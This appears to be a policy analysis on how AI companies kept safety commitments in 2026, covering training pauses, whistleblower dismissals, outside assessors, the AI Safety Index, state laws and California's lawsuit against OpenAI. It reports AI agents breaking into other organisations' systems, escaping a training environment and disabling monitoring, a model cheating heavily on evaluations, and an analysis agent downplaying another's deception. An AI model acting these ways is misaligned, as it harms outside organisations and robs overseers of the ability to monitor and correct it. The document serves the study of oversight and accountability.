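The August restrictions on Astra are the best example of a framework working as intended, because OpenAI acted on test results before anyone had used the model to do harm. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), it may have been the first time a leading company publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

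It is less clear whether OpenAI followed the rule exactly. The rule called for a halt until OpenAI had specified Critical safeguards. OpenAI drew up new security requirements and let the work that met them continue. This could count as compliance, since the company did specify safeguards. But it wrote the standard while it was waiting to resume, and it has not published a complete version that outsiders could use to check its conduct. It restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August and announced four days later that Astra was Critical.

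OpenAI's other training pauses came after something had gone wrong. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that, according to the company, its August measures weren't solely a response to the attack on Hugging Face. This is credible because Astra's test results arrived in the same weeks, but those results also make it impossible to say what OpenAI would have done without the attack. The September pause had a single cause, an agent's escape from its training environment. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that it lasted 11 days.

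These pauses were substantial. During the two training pauses, which differed in scope, OpenAI stopped important training on its most advanced models. Together they took up about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July, when the company discovered what its agents had done, and 1 October. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff couldn't proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

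The limits on Astra's cyber functions probably cost OpenAI money as well. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considers defensive cybersecurity sales a critical revenue stream and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer, yet OpenAI gave only a handful of partners full access at first. The framework required safeguards of some kind, and OpenAI's leaders chose to limit access. Some of the revenue may have been delayed rather than lost, since OpenAI sold a specialised hacking model to vetted customers two months later.

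The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence of voluntary restraint. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI later confirmed that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. No public disaster had prompted the decision. A sceptic can answer that OpenAI also had commercial reasons, since an agent that exceeds its authority is a bad product and an escape at a customer's office would have hurt the company far more than a missed launch. GPT-6.2 Astra was available by December, so OpenAI gave up one version and some weeks but kept its place in the market.

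Less is known about the other two companies. Anthropic disclosed its halted evaluations in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a month after it had admitted that its models had breached three organisations. Its promises to delay didn't cover this case, so it went further than its policy required. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said the company had delayed its launch over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Without the original launch date, nobody outside Meta can tell whether the delay was substantial or routine. Astra's delay is hard to judge for the same reason. OpenAI released it 27 days after its first warning but never said when it would otherwise have released it.

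All the pauses with known dates lasted days or weeks, and each company decided for itself when to resume. These are the easy cases in the inequality above, where q is small. The old pledge concerned the hard case, a stop with no end date while rivals catch up, which no company has yet faced in public. In a September policy statement, OpenAI called for shared international rules on when development should slow or stop, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". This fits the pattern, since a company risks much less by stopping if its rivals must stop too.

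### How companies kept an earlier set of promises

The pauses are a handful of cases at three companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) provides broader evidence, on the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House starting in July 2023. It scores 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, using what each company had publicly disclosed about its conduct.

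OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and the average was only a little above half. The companies did best at marking AI-generated content. In their weakest area, protecting model parameters from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The other five must therefore have averaged

16 × 17% ÷ 5 ≈ 54%

A score of zero doesn't prove that a company left its models unprotected, because the researchers could score only public evidence and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. The pattern is still worrying, because public evidence of compliance was weakest where outsiders can see least. Anyone can check whether an image carries a label, but only insiders know how well a company guards its servers, so much of the responsibility for checking security falls on them.

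### Who inside a company can stop a release

OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The framework requires OpenAI to document the group's decisions and to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it doesn't expressly require the company to reveal when leaders have overruled the group. Outsiders therefore don't know whether leaders have ever done so. If they never have, the group may be influential, or it may have learned not to recommend anything they would reject.

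The group's role may also have become less certain. The 2025 framework makes it responsible for assessing whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, but according to the November 2026 description of OpenAI's newer practice, the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. That description comes from a blog post and may be loosely worded. The rewritten framework should clarify the group's role.

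Anthropic gives more formal power to one person, its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant decisions on developing and releasing models and reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. The company also regularly briefs its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body that has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report since April 2026. An officer with a veto can act faster than a committee that only advises. But the officer is an employee who proposes changes to the policy together with the CEO, so the arrangement works only if the officer is willing to refuse colleagues what they want.

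OpenAI's preparedness team was responsible for assembling the evidence for these decisions. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024, and that his successor left the role in early 2025. OpenAI said at the time that several teams shared the preparedness work.

The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026 is partly about wording. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) describes an arrangement in which senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The Financial Times and OpenAI agree on this arrangement, and OpenAI adds that these staff all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

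A good argument for this structure is that a biologist who works beside the people building biological safeguards will probably understand those safeguards better than one in a separate department. The danger is that nobody sees how risks combine. OpenAI had just had this problem when the leaders who dealt with its agents' behaviour in early July didn't know what another team had seen in May. A single head of safety can solve it if she has enough staff to combine what the teams find and the authority to delay a launch. OpenAI hasn't said whether she has either.

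### Rules for employees who object

If the formal process fails, an employee may be the only person who knows of a problem and wants to report it. In its framework, OpenAI promises to investigate employees' reports of violations, but it leaves the details to a separate policy.

Anthropic sets out more of the procedure in its main policy. Staff can report violations anonymously and choose among several recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including unfounded ones. Anthropic also promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid criticism of the company) to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Under the policy, it must commission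 an outside check about once a year on whether it followed its main procedures.

Until July 2026, Anthropic shared its unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now guarantees access to them for only at least 200 employees, and the rest receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic argues that some of the information is too sensitive to circulate in a growing company. This is reasonable, but fewer people can now notice if the public version leaves out something important.

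### The October dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, whose researchers took part in the outside investigation of the attack. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces a statement in which he says the company told him it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He adds that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni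 says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denies doing.

OpenAI gives a very different account in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. The company says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It says the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also says it is extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes, which implies that it considers this case worse.

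ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reports that the researchers wrote to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, asking the company to preserve the ability to monitor its models, protect open discussion and keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors. OpenAI answered that it agreed with these requests and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI hasn't described the violations, for the legitimate reason that employers normally keep such matters private. The researchers can't easily disprove an accusation whose details they say they never received. The two accounts may describe the same events. A conversation with METR that a researcher considered part of his job could have included something that OpenAI considered confidential. Someone independent of the managers who made the decision could compare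 the evidence with the written policy and publish a conclusion without the confidential details. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which received the letter, would be an obvious choice.

Even if OpenAI is entirely right about the three researchers, the dismissals may discourage others. Suppose that ten employees know of a serious problem and that each would independently report it with a probability of 30%. The chance that at least one does so is

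1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

If fear reduces each person's willingness to 5%, the chance falls to

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a company can lose most of the benefit of a reporting policy without changing its text. Wang told her former colleagues that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why". OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing clear rules on what its staff may tell an outside safety organisation, even if it doesn't discuss the three cases.

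## Outside assessors, regulators and courts

AI companies can't dismiss outsiders for asking awkward questions, as they can employees, but they invite most of the outsiders who examine them and set the terms.

### What an outsider needs

To check a company's safety claim, an outsider needs access to the evidence, the expertise to understand it, enough time, funding that doesn't depend on the result, and freedom to publish. Strength in one of these rarely makes up for weakness in another. For example, months of testing the public version of a chatbot won't show an expert whether its training rewarded cheating. An expert with full access who can't publish may help the company fix its problems, but can't tell the public what they found.

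The access outside assessors need depends on the type of assessment. Frontier Model Forum (2025) distinguishes assessments that apply independent methods from those that check whether a company ran its own tests properly and drew sound conclusions. Assessors can often apply their own methods with little more than the model, but they need the company's data and reasoning to confirm its conclusions. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations by June 2026.

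Freedom to publish affects how much a clean report is worth. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a company has a serious safety problem, that assessors would find it 60% of the time, and that a share s of such findings survives the company's review. If the company can remove findings without anyone noticing, the chance of a problem after a clean report is

P(problem | clean report) = 0.3 × (1 − 0.6s) / [0.3 × (1 − 0.6s) + 0.7]

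If the company removes no findings, a clean report cuts the chance of a problem from 30% to about 15%. If it removes half, the chance falls only to 23%, and if it removes them all, the chance stays at 30%. Most of the damage comes from hiding the removals. If assessors can at least disclose that the company removed something important, readers won't mistake a censored report for a clean one.

### Tests before release

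Most outside assessment still consists of testing a model shortly before its release. METR (2026) describes one such test, of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR much more than a customer gets: the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, the models' unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire.

METR's main measurement failed because Sol cheated so often. Sol's estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores. That conclusion may well be right, but those other scores came from OpenAI, the company under assessment.

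OpenAI also had to approve METR's text. METR understood that this review was only to check for confidential information, and says it didn't change any conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight".

Nobody can tell from a few days of testing before release whether a finished model is behaving well or hiding its misbehaviour. Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that telling the difference requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which is the best argument for putting assessors inside the companies.

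Assessors with independent funding can still lack the access they need. The UK AI Security Institute is government-funded and has some of the most experienced testers, but it couldn't check whether OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5 stopped the jailbreak it had found. OpenAI said its own external testing campaigns had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that this left the public with only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

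Private assessors can have ties to the companies they assess. The Future of Life Institute criticises OpenAI and Google DeepMind for paying outside testers. METR doesn't take money from AI companies for its assessments, but it gets free use of their models. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this free use and its access to unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship" with the companies. It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at the companies.

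Some of these ties are hard to avoid. The field consists of a few dozen organisations, and Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths. Dependence on one company's goodwill is easier to fix. Large AI companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose the assessors and pay them from it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says the companies "can almost dictate terms" at present.

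### Two investigations inside OpenAI

The outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face went further than a pre-release test because the investigators could read what the agents had written and talk to OpenAI staff. They also published a long report under their own names. In it, Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed no additional information important to their conclusions.

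Limited time and access weakened the investigation. OpenAI first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice. They couldn't run the research model responsible for most of the activity, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the attack. They therefore couldn't test, for example, how it would have behaved if its tasks had been solvable.

The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the work to AI agents, mostly copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong points to an example from the report in which one analysis agent failed to make clear that an attacking agent had acted deceptively, and a second suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too bad. The investigators saw no sign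 that either was lying. But an investigation that relies on models closely related to those it is investigating becomes less trustworthy as the models become more capable of covering for one another.

OpenAI provided the computing for the work, which would have cost about $400,000 at normal prices. Few nonprofits could pay that for each incident, so an assessor who refuses all help from the company may not be able to do the job.

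Another commenter argues that no other industry would call such an investigation independent, and wants investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates aircraft accidents and can decide what to look into without an airline's permission. According to The Decoder, METR has made a milder proposal that companies systematically log incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers ideally doing the work or at least reviewing it.

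A second exercise gave outsiders more access but less freedom to publish. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

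The researchers found several weaknesses that agents could have used to avoid monitoring, which shows what this kind of access can achieve. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations haven't verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers had no independent right to disclose that it had done so. They expect more transparency in future. It is sensible to keep the details of a weakness secret, but OpenAI could have done that and still let the researchers say when something had been redacted.

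### The embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes many of the terms, and on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

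| Assessor | What it will examine | Time and access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what OpenAI's own monitors missed | Versions of the model from different stages of training, transcripts and monitoring records; METR sets its own priorities within the run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
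| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", with few details | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The three people who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had at most 18 working days between them on OpenAI's premises. Six people working full time for four months would have about 520, nearly 30 times as many. The questions are also better suited to inside access, because nobody could answer them by testing a finished product.

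The assessors still get much less access than an employee. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx of the safety nonprofit Nightingale says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons.

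Under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something or has something redacted, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. These terms make quiet censorship harder than it was in the summer's review of the monitoring system.

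The rule about conversations is more troubling. Assessors most need to meet privately with employees who know of hidden problems. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that involved their contacts with outside organisations. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, says they get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI has reason to be careful, because an assessor with full access could take valuable secrets to a competitor. Starting on a small scale is also a reasonable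 way to learn.

But other industries have solved a similar problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at American nuclear plants, and its rules give them the same immediate access as regular plant employees, subject to identification and safety checks. Confidentiality agreements could protect OpenAI's secrets without letting the company listen in on conversations. Mowshowitz calls the four agreements a good start but notes that nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI also acknowledges in a footnote that METR's agreement is narrower than the survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed in October.

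Anthropic moved faster on its own pledge. In mid-September, it announced an embedded partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will have employee-like access, according to NPR. But Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products to companies, and neither firm's press release addressed this conflict of interest. METR would lose free computing if it fell out with a company, whereas Accenture could lose a business partner. Anthropic's arrangement therefore looks better than OpenAI's on access but worse on independence.

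A common scale would make such differences easier to see. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that would withstand deliberate deception. OpenAI's four agreements belong near the lower end of this scale because they are temporary and depend on the company to supply honest records. An assurance level would be more informative than "independent" or "embedded", which can each describe very different amounts of scrutiny.

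### Grading companies from the outside

The Future of Life Institute doesn't need a company's invitation to assess it for the *AI Safety Index*. For the summer 2026 edition, staff collected evidence on nine companies using 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
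|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

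The best overall grade in the index was a C+. Every company's lowest grade, or joint lowest, was for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The index also covers behaviour that a company's framework wouldn't reveal. For example, reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, even though its whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper.

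The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. The institute used public documents and a survey that only five of the nine companies answered, and it had to assume that official reports were true. A low grade can therefore reflect poor safety or poor disclosure. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh the first time it didn't return the survey, though reviewers also criticised its conduct, including the sexualised images Grok produced.

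The publisher, the Future of Life Institute, isn't neutral either. It campaigns on the dangers of AI, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that disagrees with this policy can lose credit even if its safeguards are excellent. The experts did the grading, but they chose their own weights, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

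SaferAI's study of written frameworks also put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top. This supports the institute's grades less than an independent study would, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own section on frameworks. The large gaps between companies are probably real, but the small one between OpenAI and Google DeepMind could easily come from the reviewers' choice of weights. The evidence for the grades ends on 3 June 2026, so they don't reflect the attack on Hugging Face.

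### What the law requires

Laws can give outsiders rights that a company can't withdraw. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and bans misleading statements about compliance, according to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026). Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

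Whether a company has followed its own framework can depend on the framework's wording, as an early dispute shows. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI disputes this, saying the requirement covers only models that can also act autonomously for long periods. SB 53 makes companies' commitments binding but leaves the companies to write them.

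New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish and follow safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois' SB 315 will add an audit requirement from 2028, which neither California nor New York has. Until then, American developers can mostly decide whether to let anyone check their compliance.

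The European Union has stronger tools. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Those with the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that would be up to

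3% × $20 billion = $600 million

This is 600 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The Commission can also appoint its own experts without waiting for an invitation. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. The Commission's powers are less clear for a research model that a company never planned to release, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

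US federal law has no equivalent. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* describes the Frontier Act, a bill before Congress in July 2026 that would require larger developers to undergo an annual independent audit and publish a risk assessment of their internal deployment every three months. Outside testing now often starts after a company's own staff are already using the model, a major weakness that the bill would address.

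### The order against Claude Fable 5

Governments can also act without a law on AI. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it. The Future of Life Institute reports that the department used export controls and cited national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

No outside assessor has anything like this power. The order also took effect at once, whereas a fine might come years after the harm. But companies didn't know what they had to do to satisfy the government. That same month, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argued that a supposedly voluntary federal testing programme had become a licensing system with no written requirements. It said officials probably didn't know what they wanted either. The government had hired an experienced person to run its AI standards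 centre and fired him within days, and much of the centre's staff had reportedly been ordered to stop work.

The author, a former White House staffer, says he isn't speaking for OpenAI. He accepts that the security concerns are serious but objects that delay has drawbacks too. Companies earn back much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, and they need experience with real users to improve its safeguards. The need for experience is a weaker argument against delay for the most dangerous abilities, because that experience could include a successful attack. A small trial with vetted customers could provide some of that experience more safely.

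OpenAI released the more capable Astra in September, so the restrictions didn't become a lasting ban on models of this kind. A government that can stop a release in days can prevent a lot of harm. But without a published standard, companies can't prepare for the government's decision, and outsiders can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because its maker had better political connections.

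### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices, according to NPR. The accord is voluntary and carries no legal penalty.

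The accord has still had some effect, since OpenAI says its embedded programme supports its commitments under it. But each company can pick its own auditor and negotiate what the auditor sees. The accord is also easier for OpenAI to meet than Altman's earlier promise. Assessors with a narrow task and a list of approved contacts can plausibly satisfy a pledge to use an outside evaluator, but they don't have the access that employees have. The accord would be more useful if the companies published their agreements with auditors, so that outsiders could compare the terms.

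### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its embedded assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court after an investigation that included a subpoena. A coalition of 15 states had also demanded answers from OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

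California makes two claims against OpenAI, neither directly under SB 53 (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). The first is that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its development and testing, and by allowing its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

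SB 53 would probably have been a poor fit for the attack, because it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one incident, and the known damage was far smaller. The older laws don't have that threshold.

Bonta calls the attack "the predictable result" of a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. The warnings OpenAI missed in the weeks before the attack support the claim that it was predictable. The complaint also relies on newer disclosures. According to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents in use inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

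OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that California seems to be targeting one company for a problem that "every major AI lab" has found. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. His claim about other labs is accurate, since Anthropic and Meta have admitted similar breaches, but a danger known across the industry is easier to foresee. The later improvements matter more for what a court should order now than for whether OpenAI was careless in July.

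A more serious objection is that the state's evidence depends on what OpenAI disclosed. Bonta describes the attack as one of 80 known incidents. These are cases in which OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents during testing, and nobody has confirmed them as 80 separate cyberattacks. A company that monitored its agents less, or reported less, would have had a lower number. If courts punish companies for what they disclose, lawyers will advise them to look less carefully and write less down. The state can reply that OpenAI hasn't been open enough, since the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company hasn't answered detailed questions from Bonta's office. Lower penalties for incidents that a company reports promptly, and higher penalties for those it hides, could protect honest reporting.

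The nuisance claim may be harder to prove. California courts have accepted the theory against an industry before, notably against former makers of lead paint, but that paint was in many homes. OpenAI's agents are known to have broken into far fewer places, so the state needs to persuade the court that the risk to everyone else is itself a public harm.

California wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. It names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and leaves room to add up to 100 more. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalty would be

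80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That would be trivial for OpenAI. If the court instead counted a misleading statement once for each of a million Californian users, the figure would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained through unfair competition and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

The court orders that California seeks may matter more than the money, because OpenAI couldn't loosen a court order by itself. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the orders would require OpenAI to have monitoring systems and secure test environments. OpenAI says it has already introduced both, but it can loosen its own rules whenever it decides that this is safe.

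A lawsuit can also provide access that assessors lack. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal messages and question employees under oath, whether or not OpenAI has put them on an approved list. But a case like this can take years, and OpenAI will have replaced the models involved long before it ends. As of early December 2026, no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a public nuisance.

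## Whether the same practices can handle longer-term risks

AI companies could apply most of their current practices to more capable models. But each practice depends on an assumption that is only partly true today and could be entirely false for a system that people can no longer correct.

| Assumption | What depends on it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Companies can correct errors after release | Gradual release, updates, account bans | The first serious error may be permanent |
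| Models behave in tests as they would elsewhere | Capability thresholds, alignment tests | A dangerous model passes |
| A model's written reasoning stays informative | Monitoring of agents, investigations of incidents | Monitors notice harm late or never |
| People or weaker models can judge a model's work | Training, code review, audits that use AI | Training rewards work that only looks right |
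| There is time to build a safeguard after a model crosses a threshold | Safety frameworks, laws | The company must stop or continue unprotected |

### Learning from mistakes

OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to arrive in a single leap. A company that believes this can only practice for it by treating weak systems with more caution than they need, which is why OpenAI at first withheld its early model GPT-2. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and believes the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Users find problems that testers miss, and society has time to adapt.

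If a future model is too dangerous for general release, OpenAI says it might restrict the model to trusted users or release only tools that the model has developed. It also plans to rely on defence in depth, as the aerospace and nuclear industries do.

MIRI argues that trial and error doesn't work if the first serious error can't be undone. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer that MIRI published but that represents only its authors' views, compares AI development with building a bridge. Engineers know roughly how bad a bridge failure could be, because a collapse can kill people but can't kill a billion of them. AI developers don't know how bad a failure of their future systems could be.

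A company could keep getting better at safety while the danger grew. Suppose that with each generation of models the company halves the chance of a serious failure, but the share of serious failures that are irreversible rises tenfold.

| Generation | Chance of a serious failure | Share that nobody can undo | Chance of a permanent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
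| 3 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 5% | 100% | 5% |

The company would see fewer failures with each generation and could reasonably believe its approach was working, even though the chance of a permanent failure would rise fivefold each time.

Nobody knows the real numbers, so neither OpenAI nor MIRI can show whether OpenAI learns fast enough. Collman and colleagues say that disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but in their essay they mostly criticise safety frameworks and don't argue for that claim in detail. The argument that some errors might be permanent could also have justified stopping at GPT-2, which turned out to be fairly harmless.

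How well the same practices can handle longer-term risks depends largely on whether small failures come before large ones of the same kind. The attack on Hugging Face supports OpenAI's view, because it exposed a serious weakness while people could still fix it, and OpenAI noticed the next escape much faster. But a more capable model might hide its early failures. OpenAI warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

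Layered defence has a similar weakness. A capable misaligned model might look for a way past the other safety systems, which a broken engine part doesn't do. Collman and colleagues argue that covering 99% of the possible routes can give almost no protection against an opponent that is good at finding the last 1%. They recommend leaving a margin for dangers nobody has thought of, as well as guarding against the known ones, and they think the companies' frameworks largely lack such a margin.

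### What a test can't reproduce

Models already recognise some tests, but testing for loss of control would be hard even if they didn't. Evaluators want to know what a model would do if it had a real chance to escape human correction. They can't safely give it that chance, so they have to simulate one. A model that behaves well when it can't escape might behave differently when it can.

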